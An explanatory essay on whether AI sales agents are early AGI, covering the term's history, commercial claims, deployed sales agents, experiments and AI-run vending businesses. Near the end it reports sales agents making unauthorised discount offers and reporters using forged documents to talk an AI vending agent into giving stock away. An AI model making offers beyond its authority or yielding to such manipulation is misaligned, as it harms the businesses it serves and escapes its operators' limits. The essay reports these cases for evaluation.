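# Whether AI agents that run sales funnels are early artificial general intelligence, and what AGI for a bounded domain would mean

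## The claim that sales agents are early AGI, and the terms it uses

Some investors and software companies hold that AI agents that sell with little human help are already an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad, roughly human-level ability. Kinro, a three-person start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, builds such agents. It says they manage the whole sale of an insurance policy, from answering the buyer's questions to explaining the cover and quoting a price.

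### The terms

A sales funnel is the series of stages between finding a possible customer and completing a sale. It is called a funnel because fewer people remain at each stage. If a company writes to a thousand firms, forty might reply, ten of those might have both the need and the money, and three might buy. The work at the top of the funnel is mostly research and writing. Albert (2026), in *How Anthropic's business development team uses Claude to run inbound and outbound*, recalls colleagues handing him lists of hundreds of companies early in his career. For each one, he had to read about the business, find the right person and their email address, and draft a message. Further down, the seller qualifies the buyer (finds out whether they have the need, budget and authority to buy), recommends a product, answers objections, agrees a price and takes payment.

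Buyers can also pass through a funnel without meeting a salesperson. SaaStr's *How Anthropic rebuilt its sales org from scratch when demand went vertical* reports that, after the AI company Anthropic rebuilt its sales organisation around AI, 54% of the new business customers it won in the first months of 2026 came through self-serve sign-up. But customers can also buy through a web page with a price list and a payment form, so a sale without a salesperson is only weak evidence that an AI agent is intelligent.

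An AI agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and using tools in a loop. At each step, the model receives the goal and a record of everything so far, and produces either a message or a request to use a tool, such as a product search. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats until the model marks the goal as met or a limit is reached. The model inside the loop is called the base model, and its developer trained it for general use, not for a particular trade. The harness is everything around the base model: the prompts, tools, memory and rules that turn it into a particular agent. Shazal and Koen (2026) write in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* that the agents they helped retailers, travel firms and telecoms companies build share one simple design, in which Anthropic's model Claude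 runs in such a loop.

For an insurance agent, the harness might hold the list of policies, the quoting tool, rules about what the agent may promise, and a rule for the hand-off, the point at which the agent passes a customer to a human. The harness also largely determines the agent's autonomy, which is how much it decides and does without human direction or approval. In the design described in Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude*, for example, an agent that monitors a shop may propose a change, but a person approves it before it goes live.

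The distinction between base model and harness affects whether a sales agent can be called AGI. With a different harness, the same base model can write software or summarise contracts. The base model may therefore be general while the product the customer bought is not, since the product may refuse tasks unrelated to insurance or do them badly.

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which is competent at one task or family of tasks and must be rebuilt to do others. The standard example of narrow AI is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, describe AGI as a hypothetical stage at which a system matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities on any task, and add that researchers do not agree on what would qualify. Some definitions are based on whether a machine can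 pass for a person in conversation, some on consciousness, and others on the ability to learn new tasks or to do economically valuable work. Bergmann and Downie classify nearly all present AI, including language models, as narrow.

### Where the word comes from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland. Gubrud described AI that would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to think. It had to be able to replace people in work such as running a factory or flying an aeroplane, but it did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Investors now use the term in a similar way, but without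 requiring that the AI be usable in essentially any phase of operations.

The term spread by a separate route. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recounts that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI" and asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The editors objected to the existing phrase "strong AI" because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of programs such as Deep Blue, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines have minds.

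*Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the book's opening chapter by its editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, contrasts narrow AI, which shows intelligence in one specialised area, with software that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself. According to Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, many researchers in the field regard AGI as the original "AI", with the G added to distinguish it from work on particular problems. The people who popularised the term therefore chose it to exclude systems that do one kind of work well. Its meaning can change, and the book's title doesn't bind anyone today, but someone who applies the term to a sales agent owes an explanation that someone who applies it to a general assistant does not.

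### Who makes the claim

The best-known version of the claim is *2026: This is AGI*, which the venture capital firm Sequoia published in January 2026. Its authors, the Sequoia partners Pat Grady and Sonya Huang, say they have no standing to offer a technical definition and give what they call a functional one, that AGI is "the ability to figure things out." They say this ability has three parts. A system needs baseline knowledge, which it gets from pre-training, the long first phase of training on large amounts of data. It needs to reason over that knowledge, which it does by spending more computation while it answers. And it needs to iterate toward a result, as long-horizon agents do when they work at a goal for a long stretch, making mistakes and fixing them. Grady and Huang say this last ability arrived in the weeks before they wrote, when coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code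 crossed a threshold of capability, and they conclude that long-horizon agents are "functionally AGI".

In their worked example, a founder asks an agent to find someone to lead relations with software developers. The agent searches job titles and finds hundreds of profiles, but it can't tell from the titles who is good. It turns to conference talks, checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter, and looks for people who have been posting less lately, guessing that they may be restless in their jobs. This leaves three people. The agent rules out one who has just taken a new job and another who has just raised money for a company. The whole job, ending with a draft email to the third, takes 31 minutes.

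This is close to what a salesperson does at the top of a funnel. The idea appeals because nobody gave the agent the sequence of steps, and it changed course when a line of search failed. The example is weak evidence, though, because Grady and Huang name no product or client, and their account ends with a drafted email, before the candidate has replied. They do acknowledge that agents still invent facts, lose track of context and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong approach.

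Grady and Huang base much of their confidence on the growing length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates models. They cite a doubling time of about seven months, from which they project that agents will work "reliably" through a full day's task by 2028, up from their estimate of about 30 minutes at the time of writing. This trend does not show how many kinds of work agents can do, which is what "general" refers to in AGI.

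The essay's only line about selling is in a list of agents that a company can "hire". Grady and Huang write there that Day AI functions as a business development representative (who finds and first contacts buyers), a sales engineer (who answers technical questions) and a head of revenue operations (who runs the systems and figures behind the sales team). Upstarts Media's *This Startup Raised $20M From Sequoia To Build 'The Cursor Of CRM'* reports that Sequoia led Day AI's $20 million funding round, that Grady took a role at the company, and that it had about 120 customers. Day AI sells a customer-records system. Sarah Guo, whose firm Conviction also invested and whom the essay credits with the "hire an agent" test, writes under the name saranormous in *CRM was built for humans* that the software pieces together a company's scattered emails, calendar entries and call recordings, so that managers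 can ask questions and get answers based on all of it. On Guo's description, the product helps people who sell, which is some way short of an agent that takes a stranger from first contact to payment.

The start-up SellScale made the claim in its advertising. In *Artificial general intelligence for sales*, which was on a page of its investor Pear VC by April 2024, SellScale invited visitors to "interact with our sales AGI". According to Speeda Edge's *SellScale*, the product was software for outbound sales, in which the seller contacts the buyer first. Sales staff trained GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and other models on their most successful emails, and the software then tailored new emails with data from customer records and more than forty other sources.

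SellScale also explained that by a sales AGI it meant a system that would carry out entire tasks from end to end. This describes autonomy rather than generality, which is how wide a range of tasks a system can do. A washing machine also carries out its task from end to end, but it isn't general. The advertisement is also unclear about the date, since it offers the sales AGI for use now and a few lines later describes it as part of the future.

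Other announcements of AGI are not about sales agents. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, but he was talking about OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

### The argument, step by step

Neither Sequoia nor SellScale argues from premises. Filled in, the case would go like this:

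1. The agent runs the sales funnel itself.
2. Running a sales funnel takes planning, persuasion, judgement and recovery from error.
3. Whatever does all this unaided is generally intelligent to some degree.

So the agent is generally intelligent to some degree, and that is what "early AGI" means.

The claim that sales agents are early AGI is stronger than the advertising suggests. Chess has fixed rules, whereas a buyer can bring up anything, including a competitor's offer, a worry about data protection or a budget that closes on Friday. A seller has to know a little about many subjects and notice when a conversation is going badly. A system that copes with all of that is hard to dismiss as a narrow system like the chess computer Deep Blue.

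Each step, however, has a weak point. Whether an agent runs the funnel is a factual question, but most of the people who report on it have a commercial interest. The claim about what selling takes is true of humans, but chess also takes planning and judgement from humans, and Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions. Pennachin and Goertzel argue more generally that the best way to build one ability in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it as part of a general mind. The word "unaided" has to mean something like "without someone having solved the hard parts beforehand" rather than "without tools", since human salespeople have scripts, price lists and managers. In a sales agent, the place to look for parts solved beforehand is the harness. At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026*, an event for founders, Sonya Huang listed the ingredients of agents as models, tools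 and harnesses, two of which lie outside the model.

### Three things "early AGI" can mean

The conclusion is also ambiguous. Someone who accepts it may believe that the sales agent is already AGI at a low level, that it is a stage on the way to AGI, or that it is AGI within the domain of sales. Evidence for one of these beliefs may not support another.

The belief that the sales agent is already AGI at a low level makes sense only if a system can be general without being very able. Musser sets out the case that it can in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. The first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, while a pocket calculator is superhuman only at a narrow task. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, holds that AGI arrived with language models because people can ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Bergmann and Downie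 report that researchers at Google DeepMind disagree and think breadth does not count until the system performs well enough across that range.

Even if Agüera y Arcas is right, his argument does little to support the claim about sales agents. It attributes generality to the base model, so a chatbot that had never sold anything would qualify equally. Testing the sales claim would require measuring how well the agent, with its harness in place, does on tasks outside sales, comparing that with how people do, and checking whether the base model does better on its own.

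The claim that sales agents are a stage on the way to AGI is a claim about causes. Steady improvement in sales agents does not establish it, because they could improve every year just because AI companies kept releasing better base models. Better evidence would be transfer, the use of what a system learned on some tasks to do better on different ones. If training a model on selling also made it better at planning a building project, for example, that would suggest selling contributes to progress toward AGI. A correlation between skill at selling and skill at unrelated tasks would also be informative, though it might only show that both skills come from the same base model. Pennachin and Goertzel doubted that solving narrow problems one at a time adds up to general intelligence as readily as most of their colleagues assumed. They were writing before language models, so their doubt needs fresh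 testing.

"AGI within its domain" sounds like a contradiction because general intelligence is supposed to extend across domains. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume on the field, describe it as an all-round ability that isn't confined to a short list of problems or fields and carries over to entirely new ones. Yet Goertzel also grants that no real intelligence is ever totally general, and he and Pennachin call human intelligence "not all that general", since so much of it serves the situations in which people evolved, such as social life, sight and movement. If human intelligence counts as general despite these limits, a system with a narrower range might also count as general within that range.

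It is hard to say how narrow a domain can be before "AGI" stops meaning anything, since a loose definition would make Deep Blue AGI for chess. A usable definition would have to fix the domain before testing and cover every task that arises in it, including rare and unforeseen ones. The evidence would then come from how the agent handles difficult cases, such as a buyer who wants a contract term that no one has offered before or a regulation that changed overnight.

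## Establishing what a sales agent does and how much of the work is its own

Whether a sales agent runs the funnel itself depends on the deployment and can vary by stage. For each stage, it helps to ask what the agent receives, decides and produces, and what people still do. Most of the detail comes from companies with a commercial interest in these agents. Their descriptions of how an agent works deserve more trust than their figures on how well it sells, because they use the figures as advertising.

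### Finding leads, research and outreach

Anthropic's business development team gives Claude most of the work in the first two stages. As Albert describes it, a task runs overnight across all of a sales representative's accounts, often more than a hundred companies. Claude receives the sales records, transcripts of past calls, data on how each company already uses Anthropic's products, and the team's written guidance on what a good customer looks like. It decides which facts matter and how promising each account is, and by morning the rep has a brief, a score and a suggested approach for each account. People wrote the guidance and correct the results, and their corrections go into the instructions for later runs.

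Claude has less freedom in outreach. Every hour it scans each rep's inbox and drafts replies in that rep's writing style. It also drafts a first message to each new lead, but a person reads, edits and sends all of these messages. When a sales record appears out of date, Claude proposes a change with its evidence and waits for approval.

Salesforce, which makes the customer-records software that Albert's team uses, designed its outbound agent Hunter to pursue a goal for weeks. In *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, Rijo (2026) reports the company's example of a seller who asks Hunter to rescue deals at risk before the end of the quarter. Hunter turns the request into a measurable goal, makes a plan, and works out which tasks it may do alone and which need the seller's approval. It keeps track of context and progress between sessions. A feature Salesforce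 calls durable execution keeps the plan running and lets Hunter resume or adapt when circumstances change. The seller can also steer it with feedback.

How much of the outreach Hunter does on its own depends on a setting. According to Salesforce's *Meet Hunter, Your New Outbound Sales Agent*, sending a message or a proposal "can require rep approval". One company might therefore let Hunter write to a thousand buyers unsupervised, while another has a person check every email. Rijo notes that the launch announcement did not specify how companies set these approval thresholds.

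Hunter is also too new to have much of a record. Salesforce launched seven agents on 11 September 2026 and put six on sale immediately, but kept Hunter in a pilot and planned its general release for November. *Salesforce's Hunter agent gets Demandbase intent data with no extra contract* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Hunter was still in the pilot on 18 October, when it gained data from the firm Demandbase on which companies show signs of wanting to buy. It is unclear whether the November release took place. On 2 December, Salesforce (2026) announced ChatGPTforce, which connects OpenAI's round-the-clock agents to Salesforce records and keeps customers' existing permissions and approvals in place.

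### Qualification, answers, recommendation and checkout

The fullest account of an agent that takes buyers through to payment comes from Carl Johnson, a sales development leader at Anthropic, in *How Anthropic's sales team rebuilt inbound with Claude Managed Agents* (September 2026). Under the old process, a buyer filled in a form, a business development rep qualified the lead, and an account executive took over. The reps couldn't keep up with the tens of thousands of requests that arrived each month, so some buyers waited days to learn what a plan cost or whether it had a minimum number of users.

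Anthropic's buying agent now talks with these customers on the pricing and contact pages, inside the product and in emails. Customers describe what their team needs, and the agent decides what else to ask. It answers questions about pricing, security and data, then recommends a plan and a number of user licences. The buyer can then go straight to checkout. If the deal is larger or more complex, the agent passes the buyer and the full conversation to a rep. Some customers only want a quick answer and leave once they have it. Johnson says the agent holds thousands of conversations a day.

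The agent consists of Claude, a prompt, a handful of tools and a knowledge base. An Anthropic platform hosts the agent and runs its loop, and one engineer built the first version in a few weeks. Johnson found that giving Claude a goal (understand what customers need, qualify them and recommend the best plan) worked better than putting every qualification requirement in a flowchart. This is good evidence that the agent does some of the thinking itself, because nobody worked out the order of the questions in advance.

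Most of the questions were simple, and people had already answered them in Anthropic's documentation and support articles. Sales and content staff also edited the agent's prompt themselves, trying each change on a test copy before customers saw it. The team was still changing the prompt every week after launch.

Johnson also reports that customers whom the agent hands off become opportunities (deals worth pursuing) more than twice as often as leads from the old form, and that they close about five days faster. This comparison is not an experiment. Customers choose at the start whether to talk to the agent or a rep, and those who choose the agent may differ from the people who used to fill in the form. The agent then chooses whom to hand off, which can raise the rate without producing more deals. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people who filled in the form had a serious deal in mind, and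 that these 10% became opportunities. If an agent answered simple questions from 600 people and passed on the other 400, including all 100 with a serious deal in mind, the rate would rise to 25% but the number of serious deals would still be 100.

The five days are also hard to interpret. Buyers who used the form sometimes waited days for a first reply, so removing that wait could explain much of the gain. The result also depends on when the count starts, since a count that starts at the hand-off leaves out the time the customer spent with the agent. To measure the agent's effect, Anthropic would have to randomly assign visitors to the agent or the form and compare the share of each group that bought, including people who gave up partway in the group totals.

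### Negotiation and follow-up

People still do most of the negotiating. Anthropic's buying agent passes complex deals to a rep, and the company still has a deal desk (which handles unusual terms), a legal team and a security review. SaaStr's *The GTM Stack Anthropic Uses from Its Head of Industries* reports that Claude writes up requests to these teams, routes them and updates the account executive on their progress. Other companies rule out bargaining altogether. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives the prompt for Javo, an agent that sells on retail, travel and service websites. The prompt lists the offers Javo may make and forbids any others. Sales made under such a rule don't show whether the agent could negotiate.

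Follow-up before a sale gives an agent more chances to learn. *SPAR* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that contacts merchants on Alibaba's wholesale site 1688 over several sessions. After each session, it records what happened, why, and what to try next with that merchant. It also keeps a playbook of up to 50 selling strategies for all merchants, and treats each strategy as a hypothesis. A language model judges whether the strategy or an outside factor caused each outcome, and the agent ignores outcomes with outside causes. If a strategy has succeeded *s* times in *n* counted attempts, the agent's confidence in it is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which starts at one half and moves toward the observed success rate as attempts accumulate. For example, three successes in four attempts give 4/6, or about 67%. After enough attempts, the agent promotes strategies with high confidence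 and retires those with low confidence.

In a live test on more than 200,000 merchants, this agent's conversion rate, the share of merchants who completed the target transaction, was 15.8% higher than that of a simpler AI agent without a memory or playbook. When Zhang and colleagues froze the playbook at its starting state, the gain was only 9.6%, so the agent's revisions to its strategies account for a little over a third of the improvement. People supplied much of the starting point. Zhang and colleagues based the playbook's design on an analysis of 51,603 session notes from a top-performing human sales team, and they filled it with a small set of starting strategies for that kind of selling. They did not compare the agent with human sellers.

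SaaStr, which runs conferences and media for software companies, uses agents for follow-up after the sale. It says it operates with 3 people and more than 20 agents. When a sponsor signs a contract, an agent called 10K reads it, marks the deal as won, creates and sends the invoices, and turns on payment reminders. Invoicing a signed contract used to take hours or a day, and now takes less than 30 seconds. At first the agent skimmed contracts for the payment terms, and the staff had to prompt it to read all 20 pages, because unusual terms can appear anywhere.

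10K also calculates sales commissions, using a policy that the staff gave it and the record of who closed each deal. Since commissions go to sellers, people evidently still close at least some of the sponsorships, which cost from about $45,000 to $400,000. The title of a podcast with SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, "We replaced our sales team with 20 AI agents", is therefore too simple. *What real tasks are founders delegating to agents today?* (eChai Ventures, 2026), which lists the podcast, reports that SaaStr's agent for incoming enquiries closed more than $1 million in 90 days. It does not give the number of deals or the human team's earlier sales.

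### Experiments on AI selling

Experiments can show whether an agent causes sales that would not otherwise happen. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studied seven uses of generative AI at a large cross-border shopping platform in 2023 and 2024. In the experiment closest to selling, 44,614 shoppers asked a question before buying. The platform randomly gave some an AI chatbot and the rest an automatic message that no service was available. Sales per shopper were 16.3% higher with the chatbot. Shoppers who bought did not spend detectably more, so the gain came from extra buyers.

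That effect is too small for a company to credit an agent with every sale that follows a conversation. About 6% of the shoppers without help bought something, compared with about 7.3% of those with the chatbot, so roughly four in five buyers in the chatbot group would probably have bought anyway.

Fang and colleagues also found that the chatbot alone performed about as well as human support. A chatbot that could pass difficult cases to a person raised sales by 25% over no service and by 11.5% over human agents alone, although the evidence for the second figure is weak (p < 0.1). The other uses of AI helped less, and AI-written advertisement titles produced no detectable gain. Two of the researchers were consultants to the platform during the project, and another worked there.

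The largest recent trial is Tannenbaum's test of Javo, which ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. It randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, to Javo, or to an agent built on OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. On 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a qualified lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with a person.

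These results would be strong evidence that an agent can match ordinary chat staff, but Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and he does not claim that the statistics were independently reviewed. His figures also imply that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less per visitor than no agent, since Javo earned 10% more than no agent and 16.9% more than the GPT-5.2 agent (1.10 ÷ 1.169 ≈ 0.94). That would be surprising, because a much older chatbot raised sales in Fang and colleagues' experiment. Tannenbaum also published before the period for deducting refunds had ended.

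People outperformed AI in several studies of persuasion. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones at getting borrowers to repay overdue loans. Replacing the AI with a person after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by people. Choi and colleagues suggest people may be better at getting promises that borrowers feel bound to keep. UBC Sauder's *AI salespeople aren't better than humans …yet* (2025) reports a study of livestream shopping in which AI presenters raised sales only marginally compared with no presenter, while human presenters raised them significantly. These studies tested systems from 2025 or earlier, so they may underestimate current agents.

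Agents and people can also affect each other's results. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a telemarketing experiment by Jia and colleagues in which an AI system generated the leads and people did the persuading. The experiment involved 3,144 customers and 40 human sellers, and skilled sellers benefited more from the arrangement than unskilled ones. An agent can therefore look better at a company with skilled salespeople, even if its own work is the same.

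### Failures and repairs

A month after SaaStr's 2026 conference, the agent on its website was still offering visitors discounted tickets to it. The agent came from Qualified, whose inbound agent Salesforce now sells as Piper. The agent re-read SaaStr's website every day, and the site already listed the 2027 dates, but many older articles still mentioned May 2026. Lemkin discovered the mistake while testing the agent for an article. SaaStr now values its vendors' engineers, who can repair an agent, more than their salespeople.

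Another SaaStr system had graded about 5,000 start-ups' investor pitches when it began giving every pitch a failing grade. SaaStr traces the fault to a fifteenth rule that Lemkin had just added. Rules that may each look like small repairs can together break the system, and a person had to find the cause.

Sales agents can also promise things they have no authority to offer. In the Javo trial, unauthorised discounts led Tannenbaum to pause agents on two websites. Auditors found three unauthorised offers by the GPT-5.2 agent and none by Javo. In *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)*, Tannenbaum (2026) also gave a small OpenAI model five invented shopping scenarios, instructing it once to act as a general assistant and once to sell. It proposed a concrete next step in two of the five as an assistant and in all five as a seller, but it clearly chose the right product in only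 three of the five in each role. Five scenarios are too few to establish a general effect, but they suggest that a prompt can make a model act more like a salesperson without improving its advice.

Developers can often fix such weaknesses. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes a test in which seven experienced evaluators scored sales calls without knowing which callers were AI. They rated the AI about equal to people at introductions and at explaining the product, but worse at handling objections and pushing for a sale. The developers then used the evaluators' comments to revise the prompt and the model, and the scores rose. The improved agent handled those calls itself, but people had found its weaknesses and decided how to fix them.

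### A checklist for the agent's own share

Counting the conversations that an agent finishes alone leaves out the human work around them. Researchers have published scales of autonomy, but a single grade can hide which parts of the job people still do. Five questions give more detail.

| Question | Anthropic's buying agent | Salesforce's Hunter | SaaStr's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal? | Staff, in the prompt | The seller, in each request | Staff, who chose overdue payments as the problem to fix |
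| Who wrote the knowledge base? | Staff, in documentation and support articles | Sellers and managers, through past deals and training material | Staff, through the website and company policies |
| Who approves exceptions? | The deal desk and legal team | The seller, where the company requires approval | Staff |
| Who repairs failures? | Sales, content and engineering staff | Sellers, at least through feedback | Staff and vendors' engineers |
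| Who takes the hard cases? | Sales reps | Sellers | Human sellers, at least for some sponsorships |

People write the knowledge base before any customer arrives, so it is easy to overlook. The consultancy BCG advises product managers to own the content an agent uses and set limits on how the agent presents it. If the documentation already explains which plan suits a hospital, an agent that recommends that plan has done less than one that worked it out from the hospital's needs.

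Someone may remove the hard cases before the agent starts. In a 2024 experiment at Alibaba, 647 customer-service workers supervised an AI on the chats that were eligible for it and handled the rest themselves, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). A high success rate on the eligible chats would be weak evidence of how the AI would have done on the others.

Human salespeople rely on price lists and managers, so they would also do badly on parts of this checklist. An agent's dependence on people is therefore weak evidence against its intelligence, and it is fairer to compare the agent with a person in the same job. The question about repairs shows a clearer difference between them, because a competent recruit who knew that a conference had ended would stop selling tickets to it without waiting for someone to rewrite their instructions. By Johnson's account, his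 agent did better on planning, since it needed only a goal where a strict checklist might have expected it to need a script.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A software company's agent receives 10,000 enquiries in a month, which end like this:

| Ending | Conversations | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 7,000 | 0 | $0 |
| Self-service purchase at $1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | $2 million |
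| Hand-off, with 200 deals at $40,000 | 1,000 | 200 | $8 million |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,200 | $10 million |

The agent alone handles 9,000 of the 10,000 conversations (90%) and completes 2,000 of the 2,200 sales (91%), but those sales bring in only $2 million of the $10 million in revenue (20%). The company could truthfully advertise any of these figures. SaaStr reports that 54% of Anthropic's new business customers came through self-service. That figure counts customers, and the share of revenue could be very different.

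The agent's share of the work is different when measured in hours. If each of its conversations would have taken a person 12 minutes, the agent does the equivalent of 2,000 hours of work. If reps then spend an average of five hours on each hand-off, they work 5,000 hours. The agent's share is 2,000 of 7,000 hours, or about 29%, before counting the time people spend writing documentation and fixing the agent.

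None of these shares measures how much revenue the agent caused. Suppose that four in five of the self-service buyers would have bought from an ordinary price page, roughly the proportion in Fang and colleagues' chatbot experiment. The agent would have caused only 400 of those purchases, worth $400,000, or 4% of revenue. But it may also have helped with the large deals. If the reps would have closed only 150 of them without the agent's questions and notes, it caused another 50, worth $2 million. Its total contribution would be $2.4 million, or 24% of revenue, mostly from deals the reps closed.

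## Measuring agents that run a whole business

A sales agent works inside a business run by people who have already chosen the product, found the suppliers and hired the staff, and the company will survive if the agent recommends the wrong plan. Since 2025, a few organisations have handed an agent the whole business, first in simulation and then in real shops. These experiments help to judge the claim about AGI because nobody can list in advance everything a shop manager will have to deal with.

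A whole business is also harder to run because its goals conflict. Cutting prices to sell more reduces the profit on each item, and keeping the shelves full ties up money that the shop may need for rent. The effects of mistakes also last longer. Suppose an agent has $500, can increase its money by 10% a week through trading, and wastes $200 on the first day on goods that nobody wants. After ten weeks it has $778 instead of $1,297, so the $200 mistake has cost it $519. Even a careful agent will eventually make mistakes. If it has a 1% chance of making a serious one each day, it has less than a 3% chance of getting through a year without any. Its results therefore depend heavily on whether it notices its mistakes and recovers from them.

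Tests of office work usually leave these difficulties out. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues at Salesforce, 2025) tested agents on the customer records of simulated companies, with 19 kinds of task from sales, customer service and preparing quotes, such as deciding whether a lead is qualified or whether a quote breaks company policy. The best agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the request contained everything they needed, and about 35% when they had to ask a simulated user for details over several turns. They did best at carrying out set workflows, where they succeeded more than 83% of the time. They showed almost no awareness that some information was confidential, and prompts telling them to protect it made them worse at the tasks.

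Those scores are for models from the first half of 2025 and are weak evidence about current ones. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can run a business. CRMArena-Pro gives the agent each task, and each has a known answer, while a manager has to work out what needs doing each day.

### Simulated vending machines

The best-known tests of whole businesses come from Andon Labs, a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, according to IntuitionLabs. In its first simulation, an agent stocked a vending machine, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each job was simple, but a run lasted more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but that every model had runs that failed. Some models misread delivery schedules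 or forgot orders. Others entered "meltdown" loops, going off on tangents from which they rarely returned. The failures did not coincide with the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filling up, so a shortage of memory does not seem to explain them.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, gives the agent $500, a vending machine in San Francisco and one simulated year. The agent searches the internet for suppliers, bargains and orders by email, restocks the machine from a storeroom, and sets prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or promise one thing and deliver another. Even reliable ones may deliver late or go out of business, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The machine costs $2 a day, so an agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days. A run ends early if the agent fails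 to pay for more than ten days in a row. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs of 3,000 to 6,000 messages each.

By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon held first place, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The table combines the report's figures with Andon Labs' figures for selected recent models.

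| Model | Balance after one simulated year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn. Epoch AI, which tracks AI benchmarks, concludes from it that even the top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. This conclusion goes a little too far, because Andon Labs calculated the figure from an assumed daily profit. The figure shows how much money can be made in the simulation, but an ordinary shopkeeper with $500 and the same tools might make much less.

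Andon Labs finds that the best balance has risen steadily, by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though AI progress often isn't linear.

The balance also excludes the cost of running the agent. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $810 in fees for GPT-6 Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model. Subtracting those fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

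In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and start price wars, but each is scored on its own balance. In four games in September 2026, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more when they ran a machine alone, with Sol's balance 27% lower in the Arena. Only the presence of rivals had changed for Sol, so the balance depends on the market as well as the agent.

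### Real shops

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a trial in which an agent ran a real shop, consisting of a small fridge and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, in charge of it in spring 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online.

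In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase. Newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including a record of what each item had cost, and the shop now rarely had a week with a loss. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to requiring Claudius to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. An AI manager supervising Claudius helped less, because it approved most requests to treat customers leniently. As with the sales agents, people had found the weaknesses and changed the harness, so the better results are only partly evidence of a better model.

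Reporters were harder on the agent than office colleagues had been. Late in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed a vending machine run by an AI agent in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the agent's job as ordering stock, setting prices and making a profit. Reporters talked it into giving everything away, and it also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish. When the companies brought in a newer model and an AI manager, the reporters used forged documents to convince the agents that the board had suspended the manager's authority. The machine ended more than $1,000 in the red.

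Andon Labs then tried a full-sized shop. Andon Market opened in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district on 10 April 2026, run by an agent called Luna that used Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Shop Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Fortune (2026) reports that it advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and chose two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) says Luna's duties include stock, pricing and dealings with suppliers, while attendants greet customers and fill the shelves. Luna forecast a profit within three months, but the founders told the television station KTVU that this was unlikely.

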